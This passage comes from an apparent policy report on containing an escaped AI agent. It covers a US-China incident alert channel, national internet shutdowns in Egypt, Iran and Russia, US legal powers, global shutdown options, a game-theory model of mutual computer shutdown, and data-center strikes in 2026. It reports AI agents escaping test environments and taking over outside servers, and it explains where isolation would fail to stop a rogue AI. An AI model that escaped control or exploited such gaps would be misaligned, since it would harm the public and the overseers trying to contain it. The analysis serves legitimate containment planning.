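Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He, a vice-premier, have led the talks so far. They are well placed to reach an agreement, but not to judge at short notice whether a list of internet addresses shows an escaped agent. The staff would need to be able to interpret such evidence and contact the companies that own the affected machines.

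The United States and China would also benefit from reviewing past alerts together. Their navies already do something similar under a 1998 maritime safety agreement. At their November 2026 meeting in Shanghai, they reviewed the year's compliance with the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed on topics for 2027, Global Times reports. AI specialists could use similar meetings to ask why an alert arrived late or why nobody answered it.

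Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. According to EconoTimes, Chan thinks cooperation might start with technical details that reveal nothing sensitive, but he warns that distrust could hinder even this. The companies' models are especially sensitive. The Los Angeles Times reports that in April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale and stripping out their safeguards. If such a copy escaped in China, a full alert might amount to admitting the copying, so Beijing would have a strong reason to omit the model's origin.

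The United States might also send most of the alerts, because American companies lead in the most advanced AI and OpenAI's agents caused the best-documented incidents of 2026. China would then learn more about American failures than the United States learned about Chinese ones. American officials might find that hard to defend at home, even though each alert would reduce the risk that China mistook an accident for an American attack.

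### Confidence-building and probing

Supporters of the channel mostly make modest claims for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

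In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche calls the line a possible step in the right direction, but says the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Either country might therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports his view that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

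A line without rules could also help each government probe its rival. Washington might send a vague alert about an intrusion into Chinese servers to gauge China's monitoring by how quickly it found and fixed the vulnerability. Beijing might ask about an incident it already understood to learn how much the Americans knew. But that question would also test American honesty, and governments can hardly come to trust each other's warnings without checking a few of them. An accurate answer would give Beijing some reason to believe the next alert.

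Probing would be easier to tolerate if the two sides agreed in advance on what an alert must contain and which follow-up questions the recipient may ask. LaRoche's criticism is therefore a better reason to write rules for the channel than to do without one. McGuire's estimate is more worrying, because if the September agreement is close to the limit, Washington and Beijing may never agree on the rules that would make the channel useful.

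### One alert in peacetime

Suppose an agent that an American company is training escapes its test environment. It breaks into a cloud provider in southern China that hosts a hospital's records, and starts running programs there. In peacetime, an alert would have to pass through six steps:

1. The company's monitoring detects the escape. If it met OpenAI's new target, staff would know within 30 minutes.
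2. The company informs the US government. Nothing in the September texts requires this, so the alert stops here if the company treats the escape as a purely technical matter, as OpenAI's staff did with the Medicare portal.
3. American officials decide whether to tell China. Under Triolo's trigger they would, but under Chan's they might wait until the hospital suffered serious harm. Without an agreed threshold, the alert could stop here too.
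4. Officials write the message. It gives the addresses the agent used, the time of the break-in and whether the company has stopped the agent, but nothing about how the model works.
5. A Chinese contact confirms that the message is genuine and passes it to the cloud provider. If the contact is a trade official without technical staff, this could take days.
6. The provider removes the agent's programs, and China reports back. Neither government has said whether the recipient owes a reply, or whether the sender must keep the agent switched off until one arrives.

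The two governments could probably improvise the last step, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. The early steps are more worrying, because China would not know there was anything to ask about.

### The same alert in wartime

Now suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan when the agent escapes. The company would notice just as quickly, but the decision to warn China would no longer belong to civilian officials alone. The Pentagon might object that the cloud provider also serves the Chinese army, so any damage there helps the United States. Intelligence officers might want to use the security hole the agent had found. These objections would most likely stop the alert before anyone sent it.

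If the president approved the message anyway, there might be nobody on the Chinese side to receive it. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, Beijing suspended the maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but a war would be a much harder test. A neutral government could still carry the message, though more slowly.

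Chinese officials might also suspect a trick to make them disconnect the provider. They could look for the listed addresses in their own records, and a match would confirm the break-in but not show whether the agent had been acting on American orders. Even if they never settled that question, they could use the addresses and the time of the break-in to find the agent's programs and remove them from their own servers. They would have to trust the American claim to have stopped the agent, since the September texts provide for no inspection. The two governments could agree now that an alert this short may still go through during a war. The alert would reveal little about American systems, but US commanders would have to accept that they were helping the enemy repair its networks.

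## Cutting off national networks

A government that received an alert about a rogue AI, or found one on its own computers, could disconnect its country from the global internet to stop copies from crossing the border. Governments have done this for other reasons. Egypt took most of its networks offline within half an hour during the protests of 2011, and Iran spent nearly three months of 2026 almost entirely offline after the United States and Israel attacked it. Measurements of these shutdowns show how fast a state can isolate itself and what keeps running afterward.

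### Routes, names and exchange points

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, run by telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and governments. Each network holds blocks of numerical addresses and announces them to its neighbours, which pass the announcements on so that other networks can send traffic to those addresses. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet no longer has a route to it. A network can also leave its announcements in place and discard the traffic. Users notice the same outage either way, but in the second case the public records of routes look normal.

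The domain name system translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Its 13 root servers direct computers to the servers for each ending, such as .com or .ir. Without this system, most people could not find a website, but a program that had stored the addresses could still connect.

Networks link their equipment in buildings called exchange points. Vermeer cites an estimate that undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. A country whose cables all lead to one state-owned building is therefore much easier to isolate than one with hundreds of private links.

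### Egypt in 2011

Egypt had such a building, the Ramses Exchange in Cairo, owned by the state telephone company. Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, as protests against President Hosni Mubarak grew, the government ordered the country offline. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013) reconstructed the shutdown in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. Lantern, a database of censorship research, gives figures from an earlier version of their study. About 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared from the internet's routes within 20 minutes. Only 1% of test messages to Egyptian addresses then received an answer, compared with 16% to 17% on a normal day.

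The government needed the cooperation of only a few companies. According to the journalist Kenneth Corbin, Vodafone said Egyptian law obliged it to obey an order to suspend mobile service in selected areas. CircleID (2011) reported that by the evening of January 28, 91% of Egyptian routes were unreachable and only one provider, Noor, seemed unaffected. The stock exchange and two national banks stayed connected until January 31. The rest of the country came back online on February 2, when more than 2,500 address blocks reappeared within half an hour. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day.

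At the time of the shutdown, many Egyptian computers had the Conficker worm, which searched the internet for other machines to infect. According to Lantern, its searches from Egypt dropped off almost exactly when the routes disappeared. The worm could no longer reach most foreign computers, but the shutdown did not remove it from the Egyptian ones.

### Iran's blackouts since 2019

Iran also sends most of its international traffic through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A research institute runs a second gateway, mainly for universities. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the government controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another. The government has also built a National Information Network, which can keep domestic services running when the gateways are closed.

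Iran's authorities took the country offline for about six days during protests in November 2019. The monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity fell to around 5% of normal, but reaching that level took about a day because operators disconnected in different ways. During the 2022 protests, the authorities mostly cut mobile service at night, for a total of about 100 hours, and left fixed lines working to limit the economic and political damage.

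In June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Israel, Iran cut its international traffic by about 90% by filtering it at the gateway. The government said it wanted to deter Israeli cyberattacks. That stated aim makes this shutdown the closest to a containment measure, although it also helped the government control information. Millions of Iranians kept some access to the outside world through tools for evading censorship.

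On January 8, 2026, during new protests, TIC stopped nearly all traffic into and out of Iran in a little over two hours. At first the authorities also cut domestic networks and landlines. The wartime shutdown that began on February 28 was longer but left more of the domestic network running. Cloudflare (2026), an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw Iranian traffic fall to well under 1% of previous levels. Iranians could still use local messaging apps and banking services, according to Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*.

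Estimates of the shutdown's cost to Iran differ widely. Ynetnews gives $30 million to $40 million a day, or about $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion over the 2,093 hours that NetBlocks counted. Dovhaniuk, in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, reports losses of more than $6 million a day, or about $0.5 billion over the same period. Iran's communications minister acknowledged a serious blow to online businesses.

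A ceasefire in the war began on April 8, but the shutdown continued for almost seven more weeks. A government that disconnects to stop a rogue AI might likewise stay offline for domestic reasons after the danger has passed. Its enemy, waiting for an agreed restart date, could not tell whether the AI or the government was causing the delay.

### Checking a shutdown from outside

The two shutdowns of 2026 also show how hard it would be for an enemy to confirm that a state had disconnected. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compared three kinds of measurement and found that two could be badly misleading.

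Public routing records showed almost nothing unusual during the 2026 shutdowns because TIC left Iran's routes in place and discarded the traffic. Between 80% and 88% of Iranian address blocks were still announced, whereas in 2019 Iran had withdrawn many of its routes. Counts of responding computers were a good guide to the start of a shutdown but not to its end. After each restoration the count rose to about 3.6 times its level before the shutdowns, mostly because equipment at Iran's gateway was answering on behalf of unused addresses.

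The most useful check was to send test messages from five cities around the world to every announced Iranian address block. In April, about 97% of the blocks did not respond. Even this check could not distinguish a network that had been cut off from one whose firewall blocked unsolicited messages, and it did not measure traffic inside Iran.

Some services that appeared to survive in Iran had never depended on its gateway. About 98% of the observed routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, went through the company's sites abroad. An Iranian video company had placed 5 of its 15 address blocks with a British content network, and TIC could not block those without disrupting the British firm's other customers. A state that closed its gateway against a rogue AI would need to know which of its companies had such arrangements, and its enemy would probably learn of them only by testing.

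### Russia's law and its mobile shutdowns

Russia had many private operators and cross-border links, so it lacked a gateway like Iran's. The "sovereign internet" law that President Putin signed in May 2019 was meant to make up for this. It requires operators to install state-supplied filtering equipment and lets the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, take central control of routing if it sees a threat. The law also created a national domain name system so that Russian sites could work without the foreign one.

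Russia's law provides for regular drills. The government called the first, in December 2019, a success but published few details. During a drill in December 2024, residents of Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to foreign services, and reportedly to some Russian ones, for about a day. The reported loss of Russian services suggests that Russian companies still depended on foreign systems in ways the planners had missed. Russia has never disconnected the whole country under this law, and nobody outside the government knows how well a full disconnection would work.

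Russia constantly switches off mobile data, which it says Ukrainian drones use for navigation. The Moscow Times' *Mobile Internet Outages Hit St. Petersburg After Days of Disruptions in Moscow* (2026) reports that outages in 2025 totalled 37,166 hours and affected nearly the entire population. A year has 8,760 hours, so this figure adds together outages in different regions. The research firm Top10VPN estimated their cost at about $12 billion. By March 2026 the authorities were imposing restrictions in an average of 63 regions a day.

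During these outages, phones can still reach a "whitelist" of approved sites, including state services, Russian social networks and large online shops. The whitelist reportedly malfunctioned at first in Moscow (The Kyiv Independent, *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*). A law now requires operators to suspend service whenever the FSB asks. The Irish Times' *'Nothing works'* (2026) describes Russians going back to cash and paper maps, and says even pro-war reporters and regional governors have complained.

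The shutdowns probably don't stop many drones. Jacobs, in *Russia is cutting mobile data for travelers for up to 24 hours*, cites specialists who say that most Ukrainian drones navigate by satellite or internal guidance. The digital rights group Access Now thinks local officials order outages partly to show loyalty. Once a government can disconnect people easily and with little explanation, it may do so whether or not it helps. An enemy would then have trouble telling a shutdown meant to contain a rogue AI from an ordinary one.

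| Shutdown | Time to take effect | Measured loss | What stayed connected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | About 20 minutes | 91% of routes | Stock exchange and two banks, until January 31 | 5½ days |
| Iran, November 2019 | About a day | About 95% of connectivity | Parts of the domestic network | About 6 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | Several days, in stages | About 90% of international traffic | Selected domestic services | One to two weeks |
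| Iran, January 2026 | Just over two hours | Nearly all traffic | Very little at first, even within Iran | 10 to 17 days, depending on the count |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | About a day | More than 99% of traffic | Domestic banking and messaging | 86 to 88 days |
| Russia, since May 2025 | Varies by region | Mobile data; no national figure | Fixed lines and approved sites | From hours to months, repeatedly |

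The fastest of these shutdowns took less time than the 13 hours in which OpenAI's agents took over Hugging Face's servers. But the times in the table are counted from when operators began to disconnect, so they leave out the time a government would need to detect the AI and decide to act. Egypt and Iran also had the necessary equipment and legal powers in place beforehand.

### What Washington could order

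The United States has no equivalent of TIC. Its international traffic runs through many private companies, cable stations and land links to Canada and Mexico. Vermeer thinks the United States might be able to isolate itself if the American companies among the internet's largest carriers all withdrew their routes at once, but getting them to do so would be difficult. The country also has no separate domestic network like Iran's, so nobody knows which American services would fail because some part of them runs abroad.

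The president's clearest legal power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can order any wire communication facility closed or placed under government control. Congress wrote the section with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and no president has used it to shut down the internet. It probably covers internet cables, but it is less certain that it covers everything inside a data center.

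The provision on wires applies only in a war or under threat of war, though a separate provision on radio also covers a "public peril" or other national emergency. If a rogue AI escaped in peacetime, government lawyers would have to argue that it amounted to a threat of war. If the country were already fighting, the president could invoke the wire provision at once.

In 2010 senators proposed giving the president new emergency powers over critical networks. Critics called the bill an internet "kill switch", and it failed. After Egypt's shutdown, the bill's sponsors introduced a version stating that it gave nobody the authority to shut down the internet. The Department of Homeland Security does have a 2006 procedure for coordinating the shutdown of mobile service in a limited area, for example if a bomber might use a phone as a detonator. An order to disconnect the whole country would almost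 certainly be challenged in court, though perhaps only after companies had obeyed it.

### A global shutdown

Cutting off one country would leave a rogue AI running everywhere else. In a RAND study, Vermeer therefore examines whether the United States could act alone against an AI that had spread worldwide. He told Vox that people discussing such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

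Shutting down the global internet through routing would require control of nearly all the largest carriers, most of which are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect such a large disruption, and many networks would automatically filter or reverse it. Vermeer also doubts that losing the usual routes would stop a capable AI, which might set up new ones through smaller networks.

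The domain name system looks like an easier target for Washington, but Vermeer concludes that shutting it down might hinder people more than the AI. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers keep records of past lookups, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could avoid lookups altogether by using numerical addresses.

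This option is worse in a war because, if the United States shut down the root servers, its allies would probably lose service before Russia did. Russia has spent years building a national domain name system in case it loses access to the global one, while America's allies mostly rely on the root servers.

Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around, but there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. A few large exchange points carry much of the traffic, so disabling them would cause serious disruption, but traffic would still move over private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks a complete physical disconnection is impossible within any useful time, and that even a partial one would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. States at war would be unlikely to agree.

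### Electromagnetic pulse and counter-AI software

Vermeer's most destructive option, the nuclear electromagnetic pulse, would take 50 to 100 warheads to cover the contiguous United States alone. The damage is hard to predict, because a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside it to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may be better protected than most buildings. Long power lines are more exposed. The pulse could therefore black out cities while leaving many of the AI's computers undamaged but without mains power.

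Nobody can find out how well an electromagnetic pulse would work without setting one off. Vermeer's main objection is that people would need electricity and communications to fight whatever survived of the AI. If the AI had backups or protected machines, the attack could leave it in a stronger position than before. High-altitude nuclear explosions can also degrade communications in the sky, according to CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*. The state that used them might then be unable to tell a nuclear-armed enemy that it was not launching a first strike.

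Vermeer is somewhat more hopeful about counter-AI software, though it is speculative. Programs that use up the AI's computing power ("digital vermin") and programs that delete its copies ("hunter/killer AI") would both have to break into other people's machines and adapt as the AI fought back.

A hunter program would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects the restrictions this requires could make it too weak to win. But its owners could run it on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computers. An off switch in digital vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

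He suggests combining the options, for example by releasing counter-AI software before shutting down the internet, with the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the software needs a network to reach its targets. A belligerent that isolated itself early would keep out its enemy's counter-AI software along with the rogue AI, and would have to remove the copies on its own territory without help.

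### What isolation would slow, and what it would cut off

Isolation would be most useful for slowing the copying of large files. If a rogue AI's weights took up one terabyte and it could use a connection of one gigabit per second, it could send a full copy abroad in about 2.2 hours. If a shutdown left it with only 1% of that capacity, the copy would take more than nine days. Defenders across the border could use that time to patch their systems and watch for the transfer.

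The same shutdown would hardly affect short messages. Even on the reduced connection, an instruction of 1,000 characters would take less than a thousandth of a second to send. Copies already in both countries could keep coordinating through any link that remained, such as an exempted bank, a satellite terminal or an approved website. Aceto and colleagues report that the services approved after Iran's January shutdown included GitHub, where programmers store and exchange code. OpenAI's agents had used an ordinary outside storage service in much the same way.

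Copies already inside the country would also remain. During the war of 2026 Iran's domestic network kept banks and government offices connected to one another, and it would have connected the AI's copies too. Removing them would require searching those systems or switching off the computers. Isolation could make the search harder, because technicians would lose access to foreign security companies, software updates and AI models. Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate the removal without the internet.

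Cutting off a national network would quickly harm civilians. *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that alerts about incoming drones and missiles in Russia have arrived after the strike or not at all because phones had no service. A state that isolated itself from a rogue AI during a war could leave its people without warning of enemy air attacks.

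A government that cuts off its national network could also lose contact with its enemy. Iran cut landlines in January 2026, and phones in central Moscow could make only emergency calls when the Russian authorities tested a full shutdown there that March. Two governments that relied on such networks to reach each other would have to exchange shutdown notices before disconnecting, because they might be unable to afterwards.

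## Whether a state at war would switch off its own computers

Disconnecting a country from the internet leaves copies of a rogue AI running on the machines inside it. To stop them, a government would have to switch off the computers, including some its armed forces were using to fight. Its decision would depend partly on whether it expected the enemy to do the same.

### Finding the machines and switching them off

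Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, describe much of what such a shutdown would take. One requirement in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is tracing the AI to particular hardware, for example through its internet addresses. This might be easy if the AI had reached only a few data centers, but could be effectively impossible if it had spread to personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Meanwhile, governments could slow the spread by making cloud providers, online financial services and freelance-work sites check that their customers were real people.

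Switching off a known data center is simple by comparison. The government orders the operator to do it, and if the operator refuses, the power company can cut the supply and police can disable the backup generators. A few companies may own much of a country's large-scale computing. Yandex, often called Russia's Google, had six data centers in Russia in October 2026, and two of them housed its three supercomputers, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

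Personal computers are much harder to reach. Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across them. They suggest research into electromagnetic pulse weapons, cyberweapons that could reach huge numbers of machines, and blackouts of parts of the power grid. A state at war that used these methods on its own territory would cause much of the damage its enemy was trying to cause.

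Barnett and colleagues also rate how close each tool is to being usable. They see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of chips, inspecting data centers or controlling chips at the level of a whole data center, for example with kill switches. Chips that report their own location and restrictions on consumer computers are much less developed, and judging by the ratings, neither has a working prototype. These preliminary estimates suggest that a government could control its large data centers long before it could control other computers.

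To switch off its own computers, a state would first need to know where the chips were. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that intelligence agencies and police search for them using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their hardware in a monitored facility.

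That limit is meant to prevent the training of dangerous new models. It would be too loose to contain a rogue AI that already existed, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a rogue AI with one terabyte of weights could run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. The search would also have to begin in peacetime, because companies and army units would have more reason to hide their chips once a shutdown seemed likely.

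### Commercial computers in military use

A shutdown of commercial data centers would affect armies too. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* points out that armies rely on computers for communications, logistics, intelligence and targeting, and that private firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run most of the data centers involved. In 2022 the Pentagon chose those three companies and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

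Armed forces do not publish how much of their computing runs on commercial machines, which is why much of the recent evidence comes from their enemies. In March 2026, Iran hit three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the one in Bahrain because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment. According to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* in Tom's Hardware, a US Air Force contractor said that sensitive government work stayed in US-only facilities, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and "non-operational data".

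Russia makes similar claims about Ukraine. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists several Ukrainian data centers that Russia's defense ministry says it struck because the Ukrainian military used them. The ministry said one in Dnipro, hit by drones on December 2, helped process intelligence and satellite images. It called another a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defense ministry's internet traffic. An attacker has a legal reason to claim military use. Still, it would be surprising if an army that needed high-speed internet never used the main companies that supply it.

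An army with enough computers of its own would lose less if its government closed the commercial data centers. But its enemy would have no way of knowing whether the army's machines were off, and a copy of the AI that got into one of them could survive there.

### A model of two states

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Two states at war each choose whether to shut down their computers, without knowing what the other will choose.

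- q is the probability, in a government's view, that the AI threat is real.
- L is the loss if the threat is real and containment fails, set at 1,000.
- c is the cost of shutting down, set at 50.
- g is what a state gains by running while the enemy is off, set at 40.
- m is the added loss from being off while the enemy runs, set at 70.
- p₂, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that containment succeeds if both states shut down, if one does and if neither does. They are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1.

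Setting p₁ equal to p₀ means that one state achieves nothing by shutting down alone, because copies of the AI return from the other state. The table gives a government's expected result when q is 0.3.

| | Enemy shuts down | Enemy keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Government shuts down | −c − q(1 − p₂)L = −170 | −c − m − q(1 − p₁)L = −390 |
| Government keeps running | g − q(1 − p₁)L = −230 | −q(1 − p₀)L = −270 |

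Shutting down its computers leaves the government 60 better off if the enemy also shuts down, but 120 worse off if the enemy keeps its computers running. A mutual shutdown would therefore hold once it had begun, but so would both sides keeping their computers running.

In general, a government has no reason to cheat on a mutual shutdown if q(p₂ − p₁)L ≥ c + g. With these numbers the condition is 500q ≥ 90, so q must be at least 0.18. Both states would be better off with a mutual shutdown than with none if q were at least 0.10, because 500q would then cover the cost of 50. If q were between 0.10 and 0.18, each state would want the other to shut down but would do better by secretly running its own computers.

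Above 18%, the government also has to consider the chance, r, that the enemy will comply. It should shut down its computers when the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss. With q at 0.3, this means 60r ≥ 120(1 − r), so r must be at least two-thirds. The required r falls as belief in the threat rises.

| Belief that the threat is real (q) | Benefit of joining if the enemy complies | Loss if it does not | Required confidence that it will comply |
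|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −65 | 120 | None is enough |
| 18% | 0 | 120 | 100% |
| 30% | 60 | 120 | 67% |
| 34% | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| 91% | 365 | 120 | 25% |

In the earlier example of wartime attribution, one good clue raised a government's belief from 5% to 34%. A government at 34% might be willing to shut down its computers, but if it knew the enemy was still at 5%, it would expect the enemy to keep running. Its evidence would then be no use until the enemy believed it too. Players in the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran stressed the need for rapid attribution before choosing a response, and here the attribution would have to convince both governments quickly.

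The result also depends heavily on p₂. Many of those players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in their scenario. If p₂ were only 0.2, a mutual shutdown could hold only if q were at least 90%.

Raising p₁ would have opposing effects. If one state's shutdown raised the chance of containment to 0.3, a government that was at least 60% sure of the threat would shut down whatever its enemy did, because the expected benefit, 200q, would be at least as large as the 120 it stood to lose. But a less certain government would be more tempted to leave the shutdown to its enemy, so the belief needed to sustain a mutual shutdown would rise from 18% to 30%.

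### Inspections, stages and exemptions

The two states could make a shutdown easier to accept by changing its terms. The next table compares a complete, simultaneous shutdown with four alternatives. The last column assumes that the threat is real and both sides comply.

| Arrangement | Lowest q at which it can hold | Required confidence in the enemy when q is 30% | Chance of containment |
|---|---|---|---|
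| Complete and simultaneous | 18% | 67% | 60% |
| With fast inspections | 12% | 43% | 60% |
| In ten stages, without delay | 11% | 11% to 39% | 60% |
| In ten stages, with a costly delay | 18% | 25% to 63% | 40% |
| With military computers exempt | 15% | 54% | 30% |

The second row assumes that inspectors expose cheating soon enough to cut both g and m to a quarter. A cheating state would have little time to benefit, and the other could switch its computers back on before losing much. But inspections also expose secrets. If each state lost 30 by admitting inspectors, the lowest workable q would return to 18%.

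Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are closely integrated and often do the same things, so an inspector would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Checking that a building uses no electricity would reveal much less. The difficulty begins when the two sides let some computers keep running and have to agree on what those computers may do.

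Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal for governments that distrust each other. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, and they want tamper-resistant controls built into chips later to reduce the number of inspections. In the first stage, a state at war would have to let people chosen or trusted by its enemy into its data centers. A neutral verifier could make the visits more acceptable.

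*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the possibility of AI inspectors that would examine code and commands on site and report only whether a project was keeping to agreed limits. Such inspectors could protect secrets well in peacetime, but they seem a poor choice during a rogue AI incident, when each government would wonder whether they were compromised.

Shutting down in stages limits how much a state risks at one time. In the model, each side switches off a tenth of its computers, then waits to confirm that the other has done the same before continuing. If the enemy cheated in the first stage, the government would lose 12, compared with 120 in a single simultaneous shutdown. Cheating in the last stage would do more harm, which is why the table gives a range. The states have a stronger reason to finish than to start, because by the last stage they have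 already taken most of the losses but have yet to receive the benefit.

However, ten rounds of confirmation take time, and the AI could use it to copy itself to machines that neither state had planned to switch off. If the delay reduced p₂ from 0.6 to 0.4, the lowest workable q would be 18% again. Shutting down in stages would suit a slow AI, or one that investigators had already confined to known data centers.

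The last row shows what happens if the armies keep their computers on. c falls to 20, g to 10 and m to 15, but p₂ also falls to 0.3, because the AI could survive on those computers. Commanders would find this much easier to accept, and nuclear-armed states would almost certainly insist on it for early warning and command systems. Still, if q were 0.3, both states would be better off with a partial shutdown than with none, and it would protect some of the hospitals and businesses that used commercial machines. The states could try it first while negotiating over the rest.

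### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that did not expect its enemy to cooperate could try to switch off the enemy's computers by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of such attacks already restrains AI development. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals face danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage gives the state reason to hold back.

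A rival might escalate from spying to secretly damaging a training run, then to openly attacking a data center's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons. Missiles would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think data centers would be hard to protect, because no present defense can stop a hypersonic missile from hitting one above ground, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual.

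They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of working on them in secret. They expect states to break such a treaty unless it is backed by verification and the threat of force. They say the threat of sabotage, by contrast, would give states leverage to demand inspections.

MAIM is a theory about stopping a dangerous project before it succeeds or escapes, and it applies poorly to containment during a war. A threat gives a state leverage only when that state would hold back if its rival complied, but states at war may already be bombing each other's data centers. The theory could also discourage governments from warning others. A government that admitted losing control of an AI would be telling its rivals that one of its projects had become the kind of danger they had promised to attack.

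Critics object to its reliance on force even in peacetime. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, so a leader who wrongly believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack for no good reason. He adds that it is hard to make credible threats of retaliation against limited or deniable attacks such as cyber sabotage.

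In the same volume, James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, leaders have less reason to panic about a rival's AI, but they also have to be careful about bombing a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable computers. The risk of nuclear retaliation for such an attack may be smaller than it sounds, since Ukraine struck several Russian data centers in October 2026 and Russia answered with conventional attacks.

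*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient without trying to win or slow the race to advanced AI. Some kinds of resilience would help with a shutdown. If hospitals and railways could work for a while without their usual computers, c might fall from 50 to 20, and the lowest workable q in the model would fall from 18% to 12%. But data centers that can survive losing their power supply or neighbouring data centers are also harder to switch off when an AI is running in them.

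### Data centers under attack in 2026

Two wars in 2026 showed what strikes on data centers do in practice. None of the attackers was trying to stop a rogue AI.

| Date in 2026 | Attacker and target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Iran: three AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain | Outages at banks and other businesses; some data still inaccessible in September |
| Late September | Russia: at least six Ukrainian data centers | Internet outages for thousands of households |
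| October 7 to 11 | Ukraine: three of Yandex's six data centers | Two shut down completely and one damaged |
| October 14 | Ukraine: Sberbank's AI center in Balakovo | The bank said its operations were unaffected |
| October 19 | Russia: a Datagroup data center in Ukraine | Destroyed beyond repair |

The March attack was the first confirmed military strike on one of the largest cloud providers, according to the Uptime Institute, as cited by Tom's Hardware. AWS builds each region from several separate data centers so that customers can survive the loss of one, but Iran knocked out two of the three in the UAE region. Mint's *Decoded* reports that in September AWS was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged facilities. In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main hub in Bahrain again, with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims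 it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

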